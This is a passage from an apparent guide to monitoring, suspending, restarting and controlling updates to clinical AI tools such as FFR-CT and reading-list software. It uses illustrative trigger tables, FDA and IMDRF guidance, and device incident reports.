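When a monitoring chart raises an alarm, staff know that results have probably worsened but usually not why. They have to protect the next patients before finding the cause, and the protection needed depends on how seriously the tool's errors could harm those patients. A hospital can decide most of this in advance by writing down a few levels of response, with a trigger and a deadline for each.

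### Five levels of response

In a closer review, staff examine recent cases while the tool stays in use. This may help later patients but does not protect those tested in the meantime. A mandatory second check protects them by requiring an independent test or reader to confirm the output before anyone acts on it. Restriction stops the tool's use for certain patients or with certain equipment. Suspension stops all use until a named person authorises the tool's return, and withdrawal ends its use permanently.

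The tables below show how a hospital might fill in these levels for FFR-CT and reading-list software. The numbers are invented or come from the earlier calculations, and nobody has tested them in practice. In this example, both tools normally have a PPV of 0.80, and the hospital collects about nine checked FFR-CT results a month.

| FFR-CT (illustration) | Trigger | Time limit | Who decides | Evidence needed to leave the level |
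|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer review | Cumulative sum chart reaches 15 points | Finish within 10 working days | Head of cardiac imaging | Staff have corrected a cause, or the errors show no pattern |
| Mandatory second check | PPV below 0.72 over 50 checked results | Start with the next patient | Head of cardiac imaging | 34 new pressure-wire readings show no average shift of 0.03 |
| Restriction | Errors cluster on one scanner or in one group of patients | Same day | Head of cardiac imaging | The software passes a new test on that scanner or group |
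| Suspension | PPV below 0.60 over 50 checked results, results on the wrong patient's record, or an untested software version | Immediately | Cardiologist or radiologist on duty | Cause corrected, then at most 5 errors in 25 newly checked positives |
| Withdrawal | No working remedy after six months of suspension | Next committee meeting | Committee that approved the tool | A full new assessment, as for a new purchase |

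| Reading-list software (illustration) | Trigger | Time limit | Who decides | Evidence needed to leave the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer review | PPV of urgent flags below 0.72 over 50 checked flags | Next monthly meeting | Lead radiologist | PPV above 0.72 in the next 50 flags, or a harmless explanation |
| Mandatory second check | One brain bleed left low in the queue and found late | Same shift | Radiologist on duty | Missed bleeds in the next 300 unflagged head scans are no more common than at adoption |
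| Restriction | Errors cluster on one scanner or type of scan | Two working days | Lead radiologist | The software passes a new test on those scans |
| Suspension | Flags on the wrong patient's scan, or scans missing from the list | Immediately | Radiologist on duty | Fault corrected, then one day's trial beside an ordinary list with no scans lost |
| Withdrawal | Over three months, radiologists read urgent scans no sooner than without the software | Next committee meeting | Committee that approved the tool | A full new assessment, as for a new purchase |

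A PPV below 0.72 over 50 checked results leads to different responses in the two tables. With FFR-CT, each extra false positive may send someone for a catheterisation, so patients with a positive result first have another non-invasive test, such as a stress scan of blood flow to the heart muscle. This adds about nine scans a month, which seems tolerable even though an unchanged tool would set off this trigger in 6% of windows. With the reading list, an extra false flag moves a harmless scan up the queue and slightly delays the others, so the lead radiologist can look into the low PPV at the next meeting.

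The reading list causes serious harm when it leaves a scan with a bleed at the bottom, so after one such case a doctor or radiographer starts looking briefly at every unflagged head scan. FFR-CT's dangerous errors are also misses, but the hospital seldom learns about them, so the FFR-CT triggers rely on positive results. If the review finds that the software's values are too high, the second check must also cover negative results near the cut-off, such as those from 0.81 to 0.85.

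A tool can go straight to any level of corrective action. If results end up on the wrong patient's record, both tools have to stop at once, whatever their risk rating. It also helps if the next level takes effect automatically when a deadline passes without a decision. Otherwise, a department can keep a faulty tool running by postponing the meeting.

### Regulators' questions and an NHS precedent

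FDA has asked how others handle this problem but has not set response levels of its own. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the agency asked "What triggers the need for additional assessments and more intensive evaluation?" and how organisations define and respond to a decline in performance. It was particularly interested in methods that clinics already use at scale. According to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight*, the American Hospital Association replied that oversight after sale should concentrate on higher-risk devices, and raised the issue of the infrastructure and resources that monitoring needs.

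*FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* (Yoo and Bailey, 2025) summarises earlier FDA draft guidance under which manufacturers would plan how to monitor for the causes of a change, such as a shift in the input data, and what corrective actions to take. The draft guidance was written for manufacturers, so it would not cover when a cardiology department should stop using a product.

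FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI goes a little further. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the FDA paper's options for monitoring devices after sale, which include periodically repeating the original benchmark tests, having clinicians review samples of outputs, and watching for drift. According to Covington, the amount of monitoring could rise with a device's risk, though the FDA paper gives no amounts.

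The paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before sale in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards, but the value of that trade depends on how good the monitoring is. If a hospital needs ten months to notice that FFR-CT's PPV has fallen from 0.80 to 0.70, its monitoring could not make up for much missing evidence.

National clinical audits in the NHS offer a precedent for tiered thresholds. They compare hospitals on outcomes such as deaths after surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. A hospital whose result is more than two standard deviations worse than expected is at "alert" level, and one that is more than three worse is at "alarm" level. If 150 hospitals all performed equally well, chance alone would put three or four of them at alert level or beyond in each round, but would produce an alarm only about once in five rounds. This is a good reason to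 look into the result after an alert and to start a formal process after an alarm.

Many of these audits have followed a timetable that gives the audit team 10 working days to check its own data and analysis. The team then has 5 days to inform the hospital's lead clinician, who has 25 days to find data errors or explain the result. The team confirms the alarm and writes to the chief executive only after reviewing the clinician's answer. Checking the data before questioning the clinicians makes sense for AI tools too.

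Those steps take eight weeks, which is too slow for clinical AI. In that time, the hospital in the example would use FFR-CT on about 60 more patients. Auditors can't shut down a surgical department while they investigate, but a hospital can add a second check to software the same day.

Under the audit limits, the trigger also depends on the number of cases. With 100 checked results and a normal PPV of 0.80, one standard deviation is 4 percentage points, so the alert level is 0.72 and the alarm level is 0.68. With 50 results, the standard deviation is 5.7 points. The 0.72 trigger that Ardic and Dinc suggest for 50 cases is therefore only 1.4 standard deviations below normal, which would not count as an alert in an NHS audit.

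### Finding the cause

| Cause | What points to it | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Data fault | Errors start suddenly; images are incomplete or in a different format | Repair the data feed and rerun the affected scans |
| Software version | Old scans now give different results | Return to the earlier version |
| New equipment | Errors cluster on one scanner or scanning protocol | Restore the old settings, or restrict use until staff have tested the scanner |
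| Changed patient mix | PPV and the number of positives fall together, while accuracy within each group stays the same | Adjust the expected values, if every group's accuracy is acceptable |
| Misuse | Errors cluster in patients or situations outside the approved use | Correct how staff order or use the test |
| Real loss of accuracy | Errors continue in similar patients with sound images and the same version | Restrict or suspend, then ask the manufacturer for a correction |

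Staff can separate several of these causes with one test. The hospital keeps a few dozen old scans for which it has pressure-wire readings, and runs them through the software again after an alarm. If the ratios have changed, the software or how it receives the scans has changed, because the scans are the same. If the ratios match the earlier ones, the cause is more likely to be the newer images, the patients or how doctors use the results. Some manufacturers process scans on their own servers, so the hospital should check that its contract allows these reruns.

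Data faults are worth checking early because they are fairly common and often easy to repair. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) provides a checklist of changes that can make a clinical model fail. Its supplement describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly became less accurate because the hospital had switched to records software that stored even identical measurements differently. The researchers solved the problem by changing the data input.

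Images can also change in ways that are easy to miss. Ong, Struyven and colleagues (2026), in *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, exported one eye scan in three file formats. The copies' pixels differed only slightly, but a model that outlines the layers of the eye got one copy right and made errors on the other two.

When a model's accuracy falls, the most obvious recent change is not always the cause. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) looked for shifts in the records of seven Toronto hospitals. Two of the hospitals had introduced a more sensitive version of troponin, a blood test for heart damage. That change would have stood out on a list of new equipment, but it produced no detectable shift. At another hospital, doctors changed how many of two other blood tests they ordered.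 This did produce shifts, and a model that predicted deaths became less accurate for patients with respiratory disease.

A change in the patient mix can expose a weakness the model already had, even though it seems to clear the software. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* describes a demonstration model for diabetic eye disease whose sensitivity ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 between ethnic groups. Suppose patients from the worst-served group rise from 20% to 40% of those with the disease, and the model catches 79% of cases in everyone else. Overall sensitivity then drops from 73% to 67%, although the model is the same. Lowering the expected value to 67% would silence the alarm, but the model would still miss half the cases in the worst-served group, as it did before the mix changed.

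Misuse can be unintentional. The supplement from Finlayson and colleagues describes a commercial melanoma classifier whose specificity changed by up to 40% depending on whether a doctor had marked the skin with a surgical pen. The simplest remedy is to photograph the skin before marking it.

### Why retraining is often the wrong first step

Recalibration adjusts a model's outputs, while retraining fits the model itself to new data. Both are popular remedies. Retraining appears in all 14 rows of the checklist from Finlayson and colleagues, although in some rows another check or remedy comes first. Ardic and Dinc list both as responses to their more serious FFR-CT trigger, and they also want hospitals to investigate the patients, images, workflow and recent updates.

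That investigation has to come first because a correction for the wrong cause can create new errors. Suppose a hospital replaces one of its two CT scanners, and FFR-CT ratios from the new scanner come out 0.03 too low, which sends some patients to catheterisation needlessly. If the manufacturer changes the software to add 0.03 to every ratio, results from the new scanner will be correct, but those from the old scanner will be 0.03 too high, and patients with a true value just below 0.80 will be falsely reassured. Restricting the software to the old scanner would have protected both groups while the hospital worked on the new scanner's settings.

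Retraining on faulty data has a similar effect. If the images arrive in the wrong format, the model learns to read that format and fails again when somebody repairs the feed.

Retraining is also slow. Ong and colleagues point out that the team has to diagnose the drift, collect and label representative new data, validate the result, and guard against "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses an ability it had before. They encountered this risk with a model that had learned to outline a layer of blood vessels in healthy eyes but failed in diseased ones. Training it on diseased eyes improved the outlines, but they then had to consider whether it still worked on healthy eyes. A hospital with nine checked FFR-CT results a month, nearly all of them positive, has very little data for retraining.

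The case for updating is stronger when a model's outcomes arrive quickly. Subasri and colleagues tested updating with records of 143,049 patients on general medical wards. Their model predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They trained it on admissions from 2010 to 2018, then simulated its use from March 2019 to August 2020. A detector checked the latest 14 days of data for a shift, without using data on who had died, and a significant shift triggered an update with more recent records. These updates significantly improved the model's performance during the COVID-19 pandemic. The detector also found shifts in April 2020 that did not appear when the researchers compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data.

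The result is encouraging, but it comes from a simulation in which no clinician used the predictions. The detector worked without outcome data, but updating the model required it, and a hospital learns of deaths on its wards far sooner than it learns that FFR-CT missed a narrowing. Subasri and colleagues also tuned the update interval, the amount of past data and the threshold for detecting a shift. A hospital would have to choose those settings before it knew what shifts would occur.

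Ong and colleagues conclude from their own cases that the choice of strategy depends less on the source of a shift than on how badly and in what way performance has declined. That may be right for researchers who are adapting their own model and have time to experiment. For a hospital with patients waiting, the cause matters more because it determines whether staff can fix the problem today or must wait for the manufacturer.

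Hospitals seldom publish accounts of switching off a clinical AI tool. In April 2020, the University of Michigan hospital's AI committee deactivated a widely used sepsis warning model from Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic records. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection. According to Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee, the model had begun to give spurious alerts because the pandemic had changed the hospital's patients and, with them, the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that alerts jumped across four health systems even though the hospitals had fewer patients.

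Of the causes listed above, this was a real loss of accuracy following a change in patients. Retraining would have required enough COVID-19 patients with known outcomes, which no hospital had in the first weeks. The committee could turn off the alert at once, and clinicians could still diagnose sepsis without it. The letter gives no figures on false alerts or later patient outcomes, so the case shows that a committee can act quickly but not how much harm it prevented.

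### When the tool fails during a procedure

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person stops or overrides a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, which uses combined data to prevent future harm. Everything so far in this section is systemic, and monthly statistics can't help a patient who is already in surgery. Sinus navigation therefore also needs real-time oversight, which the surgeon has to provide within seconds.

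The surgeon first needs a way to cross-check the display. Before the operation, the team picks several bony landmarks that the CT scan shows are intact, since disease or earlier surgery may have altered the usual ones. The surgeon touches one at the start, whenever the patient's head or the tracking equipment has moved, and before working near the eye socket or the base of the skull. The landmark should be close to the area of danger, because a display can be accurate at the front of the nose and several millimetres off further back.

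The stop rule sets the largest acceptable error. In the earlier invented example, the display's average error was normally 1.5 mm, with a standard deviation of 0.6 mm. If errors follow a normal distribution, a 3 mm limit would stop a properly working system in about 1 check in 160. With five checks per operation and 50 operations a year, that is one or two needless stops a year. If the tracker slips and the average error rises to 4 mm, a single check would detect it about 95% of the time. If the average error rises only to 3 mm, half of the checks would miss it, so the surgeon still has to watch for smaller disagreements between the display and the endoscope.

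When an error exceeds the limit, the surgeon stops relying on the display, realigns it with the CT scan once and checks again. If the second check fails, a nurse switches the screen off for the rest of the operation. Leaving it on would tempt people to glance at it, and studies of automation bias suggest that some would believe it.

The team then needs a way to continue. The surgeon might finish the safer parts with the endoscope and the original scan, call a senior colleague, or leave the tissue next to the skull base for a later operation. This choice is much easier if the surgeon has listed beforehand which steps they would be willing to do without navigation. If there are none, the hospital should have a spare system in the room.

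Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. A surgeon who has used navigation in every operation for years is close to that position, even with a clear stop rule. Teams therefore have to practise switching to surgery without it, in simulation or during straightforward operations, though how often is unclear. After any confirmed failure, the system stays out of use until an engineer has tested it.

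### When switching off does harm

Suspending a clinical AI system can be riskier than leaving it running. Automated insulin delivery systems, for example, read a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjust an insulin pump, including while the person sleeps. Trials have generally found that people spend more of the day in their target glucose range with such a system than when they adjust the pump themselves. If the algorithm becomes slightly less accurate, suspending it could leave thousands of people with worse glucose control than if it had kept running.

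The right corrective action depends as much on the kind of failure as on its size. If a glucose sensor reads far too high, an automated insulin delivery system may give insulin to someone whose glucose is already low, so it has to stop immediately. If the system has only become slower to correct high readings, it would be better to keep it running with tighter alarms while the manufacturer works on a remedy.

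For FFR-CT, the same comparison can use the FORECAST trial, in which invasive angiography was 6 percentage points less common with selective FFR-CT than under standard care. If that difference applies to the 67 patients the hospital would have tested in two months, suspending the software for that time would lead to about four more invasive angiograms. Leaving it on with a PPV of 0.70 instead of 0.80 would lead to about two more unnecessary angiograms among the 18 positive results in the same period. Judged by angiograms alone, suspension would do more harm than the fault. The harms would be equal at a PPV of roughly 0.58, which is why the rule in the illustrative table is to suspend FFR-CT below 0.60 and require a second check before that.

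This calculation is rough. Some of the four extra catheter tests would find disease that needs treatment, but FORECAST counted everyone in the group, including patients who never had FFR-CT, so the increase among those who would have had it may be larger. The calculation also leaves out missed narrowings. If the fault makes the software read too high, patients with dangerous disease go home, and suspension may be right even though the PPV looks excellent.

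The rule for pausing already accounts for the harm of a needless pause, but hospitals can easily estimate that harm once and never update it, even though it tends to grow as staff come to depend on a tool. A hospital that gives up its stress-scan appointments because FFR-CT has replaced them may find two years later that its fallback has a three-month waiting list. To be able to suspend the software, the hospital needs to keep some of that capacity.

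### Why restarting needs more evidence than stopping

A hospital may suspend a tool on a fairly weak suspicion, but it shouldn't restart the tool just because that suspicion has weakened a little. During a needless suspension, staff complain and patients wait every day, so people have a reason to end it, but a mistaken restart can go unnoticed for months because the hospital relies on the same slow monitoring to catch the fault again.

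As in the earlier scanner example, the physicists put the chance of a serious fault at 10%, and the hospital pauses FFR-CT before checking any results. Suppose a missed fault is 19 times as harmful as a needless pause, so the hospital should pause when the chance of a fault is above 5%. Testing then shows that PPV on the new scanner is 0.60 instead of 0.80. The manufacturer supplies a correction that staff think has a 70% chance of working, which leaves a 30% chance that the fault remains.

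To bring 30% below 5%, the hospital needs data. Each correct positive result is 0.75 times as likely if the fault remains (0.60/0.80), and each error is twice as likely (0.40/0.20). After 25 checked positives with 5 errors, which is what a sound tool would produce on average, the odds of a remaining fault are:

(0.30/0.70) × 0.75^20 × 2^5 = 0.043

That is a probability of about 4%, just low enough to restart. Stopping took no cases, and restarting took 25.

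The 25 results can come from stored scans if the fault was in the software. A scanner fault requires new scans, so the hospital has to run the software silently while patients have their usual tests. Collecting 25 positives with wire readings could take three months or more. Even a sound tool would make more than five errors in 25 results 38% of the time, and the hospital would then have to collect more results before deciding.

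The corrected software can pass the test and still have smaller faults. If the correction had raised PPV only to 0.70, the software would still make five or fewer errors, and so pass, 19% of the time. It should therefore return to use with a mandatory second check, whatever tests it has passed, and that check should stay until enough new wire readings have come in.

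## Controlling changes to the tool

In 2021, Acclarent, which sells equipment for ear, nose and throat surgery, added machine learning to its TruDi sinus-navigation system. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of a patient injury during the system's roughly three years on the market before the change, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. According to those reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly after the system allegedly gave surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. Cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

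Both stroke patients sued in Texas, claiming that the AI contributed to their injuries, and both suits were ongoing in February 2026. Acclarent denies the claims and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that there is "no credible evidence" that TruDi or its AI caused any of the alleged injuries. Reuters could not verify the patients' claims independently.

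The comparison doesn't establish that the AI caused the injuries. FDA device reports can be incomplete and are not meant to determine causes. The number of operations is also missing, so the rise from fewer than three reports a year to about 25 could reflect a worse product or greater use. If surgeons performed 4,000 operations before the change and 50,000 after it, both periods had two reports per 1,000 operations. If they performed only 10,000 after it, the rate rose fivefold.

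Other explanations are possible. Doctors may report problems more readily once a product has attracted attention. The same surgeon, who was also a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations that led to lawsuits, so the two cases are not independent evidence about the software. Acclarent said the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates a path between two points that the surgeon chooses. Marking the instrument's position may be a separate function, although an update can affect parts of a program that its developers did not mean to change.

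A hospital could learn more by recording the software version used in every operation and counting the operations. It could also test each new version on a plastic head with landmarks at known positions. With the spread of errors assumed earlier (a standard deviation of 0.6 mm), touching 20 landmarks would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about a third of a millimetre in the average error. Failing this test would be a good reason not to install the new version, but passing it wouldn't prove that the version is safe in patients, because a plastic head doesn't move or have distorted anatomy.

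Other AI devices besides TruDi have had reported problems. Reuters describes a 2025 research letter in *JAMA Health Forum* that linked 60 FDA-authorised AI devices to 182 recalls, or about three per device. Roughly 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. This suggests that many faults appear early, which supports watching a new product closely at first. The figures don't show how many recalls followed a software update.

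### What a predetermined change control plan allows

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new FDA submission before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets it get permission for such changes in advance. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current guidance on PCCPs for AI devices, is final but non-binding. But once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer has to follow it.

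The first of a plan's three parts describes the planned modifications. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. The manufacturer also states whether people or software will apply them, whether every site will receive the same version, and how often updates will come. Suitable changes include retraining a model on more data of the same kind, accepting images from additional scanner models, and improving performance in a subgroup of the patients already covered.

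The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The test data must stay separate from the training data and should generally come from different sites. The manufacturer fixes the pass criteria beforehand. If a change fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the problem, it records the failure and does not release the change. It may repeat the test if it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan, which is reasonable after a computer crash but leaves some room for judgement.

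In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer compares the device with and without each change, weighs the benefits and risks, and considers how the changes affect one another. Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together, as might happen if one update made FFR-CT accept blurrier scans and another made it more sensitive to calcium.

The FDA gives the example of an intensive-care monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable. Under the monitor's plan, the manufacturer may retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity stays within a fixed margin of the original device's. If the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new submission to claim that ability, because the plan included no test of it.

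A plan can't take a device outside its intended use, and the FDA generally expects changes under the plan to stay within the approved indications, meaning the conditions and patients the device is for. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025) summarises another of the agency's examples, software that analyses skin lesions. Under its plan, the manufacturer may add smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification, but not thermal imaging or a version for patients. Most changes to the plan also need a new submission. Departing from the plan can make the device illegal to sell.

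Hospitals should not assume that the FDA has reviewed every update they receive. A change too small to need a submission doesn't need a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) either, and the manufacturer only has to document it. The manufacturer initially decides whether a change is that small.

The guidance is less definite about what happens after release. The FDA expects manufacturers to monitor safety and performance as they make changes, but rollback appears only in an appendix of example questions, where the agency asks whether there will be criteria or a plan for it, "if applicable". Ballard Spahr lists rollback criteria among the contents of the protocol, which overstates how firmly the FDA expects them. The agency also asks in the appendix whether users can decline an update and whether they will see the version number beside each result. A hospital can ask a vendor the same questions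 before signing a contract.

### One update from release note to full use

Ardic and Dinc set out a sequence in which hospitals log a change, test it locally, release it in stages, monitor it more closely, and then either extend it to everyone or roll it back. In an invented example, the manufacturer of an FFR-CT product has retrained the part of the software that traces the artery wall.

According to the release note, sensitivity has risen from 88% to 91% and specificity has fallen from 82% to 79%. For the 1,000 narrowings in the first section's table, that means 12 fewer misses and 18 more false positives. The manufacturer could reasonably call this an improvement, since a miss can do permanent damage, but PPV falls from 77% to 74% and more patients go to the catheter laboratory. Ardic and Dinc advise hospitals to reserve capacity for extra false positives during a staged release.

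The head of cardiac imaging then reviews the risk by asking which results could change, in which patients, and whether and how quickly the hospital can return to the old version. Correcting a spelling mistake in the report needs little more than a check that nothing else has changed. This update involves retraining, which can alter any result, so it goes through every step.

The next step is a site acceptance test, the hospital's own check before the new version goes live. Ardic and Dinc include confirming that the right data go in and the right results come out, testing performance on a small local sample, and rehearsing the workflow, including how clinicians override a result. For the sample, the hospital runs 60 stored scans through both the old and new versions. The scans come from all the hospital's scanners and include patients with heavy calcification and results close to 0.80.

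Suppose the difference between the two versions' ratios for the same scan has a standard deviation of 0.03. The average difference over 60 scans then has a standard error of 0.03/√60, or about 0.004. If the hospital accepts an average change of up to 0.01 in either direction, an update with no systematic shift will fail about 1% of the time, and one that shifts every ratio by 0.02 will pass less than 1% of the time. Doctors also look at each scan whose ratio has crossed 0.80, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

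The comparison doesn't require a pressure-wire reading for every scan, so it can include patients with negative results, who seldom have one. Without a reading, it can show that the versions differ but not which is right. A planned improvement might fail the 0.01 limit for a good reason. The hospital then needs to review its existing wire readings and the manufacturer's explanation before proceeding.

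In the staged release, the hospital uses the new version for patients from one scanner and the old version for the rest. Anyone with a positive result from the new version has another non-invasive test before catheterisation. The hospital waits until it has checked 10 positives with the wire, which takes about two months if that scanner handles half the patients. It extends the release if there are two errors or fewer, collects more results if there are three or four, and rolls back if there are five or more.

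If the true PPV is 0.80, the new version will pass straight away 68% of the time and be rolled back needlessly 3% of the time. If the true PPV is only 0.60, it will still pass 17% of the time. Checking ten results will therefore catch some bad updates but not all, so closer monitoring has to continue after the release. Ardic and Dinc suggest reviewing results more often than monthly after an update.

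While two versions are in use, doctors also need to know which one produced each result. A patient whose ratio was 0.82 in March and 0.79 in September may appear to have worsening disease when only the software has changed. Running the March scan through the new version would show whether the software caused the difference. The FDA asks manufacturers whether they will rerun earlier patients' data and tell users about clinically meaningful differences.

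Rolling back the tool protects future patients, but the hospital still has to find everyone whose treatment may have depended on the faulty version. At 400 patients a year, two months of full use would leave about 67 results to recheck, or about 33 if the new version had run on only one scanner. If the manufacturer processes scans on its own servers, it may move every customer to the new version at once and retire the old one. The hospital then can't stage the release or roll it back unless its contract provides for both.

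### More checks for the riskier tool

IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft known as N93, supports scaling these checks to risk. Old data from the site may be enough to confirm that some devices work properly after installation, while complex workflows may need a trial period with human oversight. IMDRF also recommends considering a phased release across several hospitals, which can reveal problems with particular patients or equipment before every hospital has the device. The draft doesn't give sample sizes, so the numbers below are illustrations that nobody has tested in practice.

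| | Reading-list software | FFR-CT |
|---|---|---|
| Stored scans | 30 head scans with known bleeds | 60 heart scans, at least 20 of them between 0.75 and 0.85 |
| Pass criterion | The new version flags every bleed that the old one flagged | Average change of at most 0.01, and an explanation for every scan that crosses 0.80 |
| Staged release | One week of day shifts | One scanner, until the wire has checked 10 positives |
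| Supervision | The radiologist on duty looks briefly at unflagged head scans | A second test for every positive, and a second reader for negatives from 0.81 to 0.85 |
| Approval for full use | Lead radiologist | The committee that approved the tool, on the advice of the head of cardiac imaging |
| Rollback | A bleed left low that the old version would have flagged, or any missing scan | Five or more errors in 10 checked positives, or a result on the wrong patient's record |

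The reading-list software starts on day shifts, when several radiologists are clearing the list. If the new version flags all 30 bleeds that the old one flagged in a test, it could still miss up to about 10% of the bleeds the old one would catch. The hospital can reduce that uncertainty with little extra work by testing 300 bleeds instead, since radiologists have already read the scans. Confirmed results are much harder to get for FFR-CT. A hospital should therefore treat the sample sizes as minimums and test more cases wherever the results are already available.

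### Changes without a release note

Some changes are never reported to the people responsible for the tool. A CT department may install new image-reconstruction software without thinking of it as a change to FFR-CT. The change won't show up in the stored scans either, because they were made before the software was installed. The hospital needs a rule that any change to a scanner is also recorded in the FFR-CT change log, and it should compare the ratios from that scanner before and after the change.

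An altered operating threshold is easier to miss because the model stays the same. Suppose reading-list software scores each head scan and flags those above a certain score. Among 1,000 scans, 100 of which show bleeds, it flags 80 scans with bleeds and 20 without. After someone lowers the threshold, the software flags 90 scans with bleeds and 60 without. PPV falls from 80% to 60%, but the software misses half as many bleeds. The lower threshold may be better at night, when an unflagged scan can wait for hours, and worse when the extra flags delay other urgent patients. The hospital should choose the threshold deliberately and record it with the version number.

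Changes made further up the supply chain are the hardest to see. Suppose a hospital uses software built on a general-purpose language model to read referral letters and suggest which patients should have FFR-CT. The software's vendor may rent the model from another company. If that company replaces the model, the software can behave differently under the same name and version number.

IMDRF lists deterioration caused by changes in such third-party models among the risks that manufacturers have to manage. It advises them to check a model's version history, how often its supplier updates it and what support the supplier promises. A hospital can ask for the same information and for notice before the model is replaced. Notice is especially important because rollback may be impossible once the supplier has withdrawn the old model.

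The hospital can also run the same 50 letters through the software every week and compare the answers. Some language models answer the same question differently even when nothing has changed, so staff should first run the letters several times to measure the normal variation. If two runs usually disagree on one or two letters and this week's run disagrees with last week's on nine, someone should ask the vendor what has changed. Staff can do the same for FFR-CT with stored scans, where the results should normally be identical.

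### Keeping the original as the reference

A manufacturer that tests each update only against the previous version can miss a slow decline in performance, as can a department that compares each quarter only with the last. In this hypothetical series of updates, the manufacturer releases an update if its sensitivity is no more than 2 percentage points below the previous version's.

| Version | Sensitivity | Change from previous version | Change from original |
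|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.0% | | |
| First update | 86.5% | −1.5 points | −1.5 points |
| Second update | 85.0% | −1.5 points | −3.0 points |
| Third update | 83.5% | −1.5 points | −4.5 points |
| Fourth update | 82.0% | −1.5 points | −6.0 points |

Every update passes, but the fourth version misses about 10 more patients a year than the original if 160 of the hospital's patients have a narrowing that restricts flow. The second update would have failed if it had been compared with the original.

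The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the last modified version. If earlier updates had raised sensitivity from 88% to 92%, a new one could fall back to 88% and still match the original, and only the comparison with the last modified version would show that patients had lost the improvement.

US law applies a similar principle to the 510(k) route, which compares a new product with an older one. If the older product has a PCCP, the company must compare its new product with the version authorised before any changes under that plan. But once the FDA has cleared the modified version in a later submission, that version can become the reference. A series of clearances could still gradually lower the standard, though the FDA would review each one.

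The hospital saves the scans from its first acceptance test, the original version's results and any wire readings as its own reference. It should not give these scans to the manufacturer for training, because a model trained on them will probably do better on them than on new patients. The FDA raises a related problem, that developers who repeatedly use the same test data can gradually learn what it takes to pass. Adding some recent scans to each test helps reduce this risk.

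A fixed reference also becomes outdated. Scans from 2026 may poorly represent the patients and scanners of 2032, and the original version of the tool may no longer work with newer scanners. The hospital can then add a second reference, but it should keep the first in its reports and explain the difference. It should do the same when an update deliberately gives up some specificity to gain sensitivity. The expected PPV has changed in that case, but simply replacing 77% with 74% makes it easier for the next committee to lower the figure again, to 71%.

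### Locked or updated models

A locked model gives the same output for the same input until the manufacturer changes it. Ardic and Dinc describe a continuing dispute over whether medical AI should stay locked after approval or adapt over time. Evidence about a locked model is easier to interpret, but an updated model may perform better under drift. They consider the predetermined change control plan (PCCP) a pragmatic compromise and note that little evidence compares the long-term safety of the two approaches.

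Supporters of locked models can point out that evidence applies only to the version tested. If the manufacturer of the FFR-CT software releases an update every three months, each version collects only about 27 of the hospital's 107 checked results a year. The 50-case trigger described earlier needed about 90 checked results on average to detect a fall in PPV to 0.70, so most versions would be replaced before the hospital could detect such a fall. Clinicians would also have less time to learn where each version tends to fail.

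The argument for updating is that the hospital keeps changing even when the software is locked. Updating helped in the Toronto simulation described in the previous section, although that model's outcomes were known within two weeks.

The choice therefore depends largely on how fast conditions change compared with how fast the hospital can check the results. Frequent updates are easier to justify for reading-list software, because a radiologist reads every scan within hours, so the hospital soon knows if a new version misses bleeds. For FFR-CT, one or two well-tested updates a year seem preferable, unless a known fault is harming patients. Security fixes are an exception because delaying them is also risky, but the hospital can still test each fix on stored scans before installing it.

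Models that update themselves are harder to justify for invasive decisions. The FDA will consider plans for automatic changes and suggests that manufacturers set limits on them. It will also consider plans for local adaptations, in which each hospital has its own version. A local version may suit the hospital's scanners better, but results from other hospitals are then weaker evidence of its safety, and pooling cases across hospitals no longer solves the shortage of data. IMDRF distinguishes between choosing from settings that the manufacturer has validated and retraining the model on local data. Validated settings are much easier for a hospital to test than a retrained model.

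### Rules in the EU, the UK and elsewhere

The EU Medical Devices Regulation distinguishes "significant" from "substantial" changes. The term "significant change" matters mainly for older devices still sold under certificates from the previous law. If the manufacturer significantly changes such a device's design or intended purpose, the device loses its transitional status and needs certification under the current regulation, which can discourage useful improvements. For devices already certified under the regulation, the manufacturer must tell its notified body, the organisation that certifies the device, about substantial changes.

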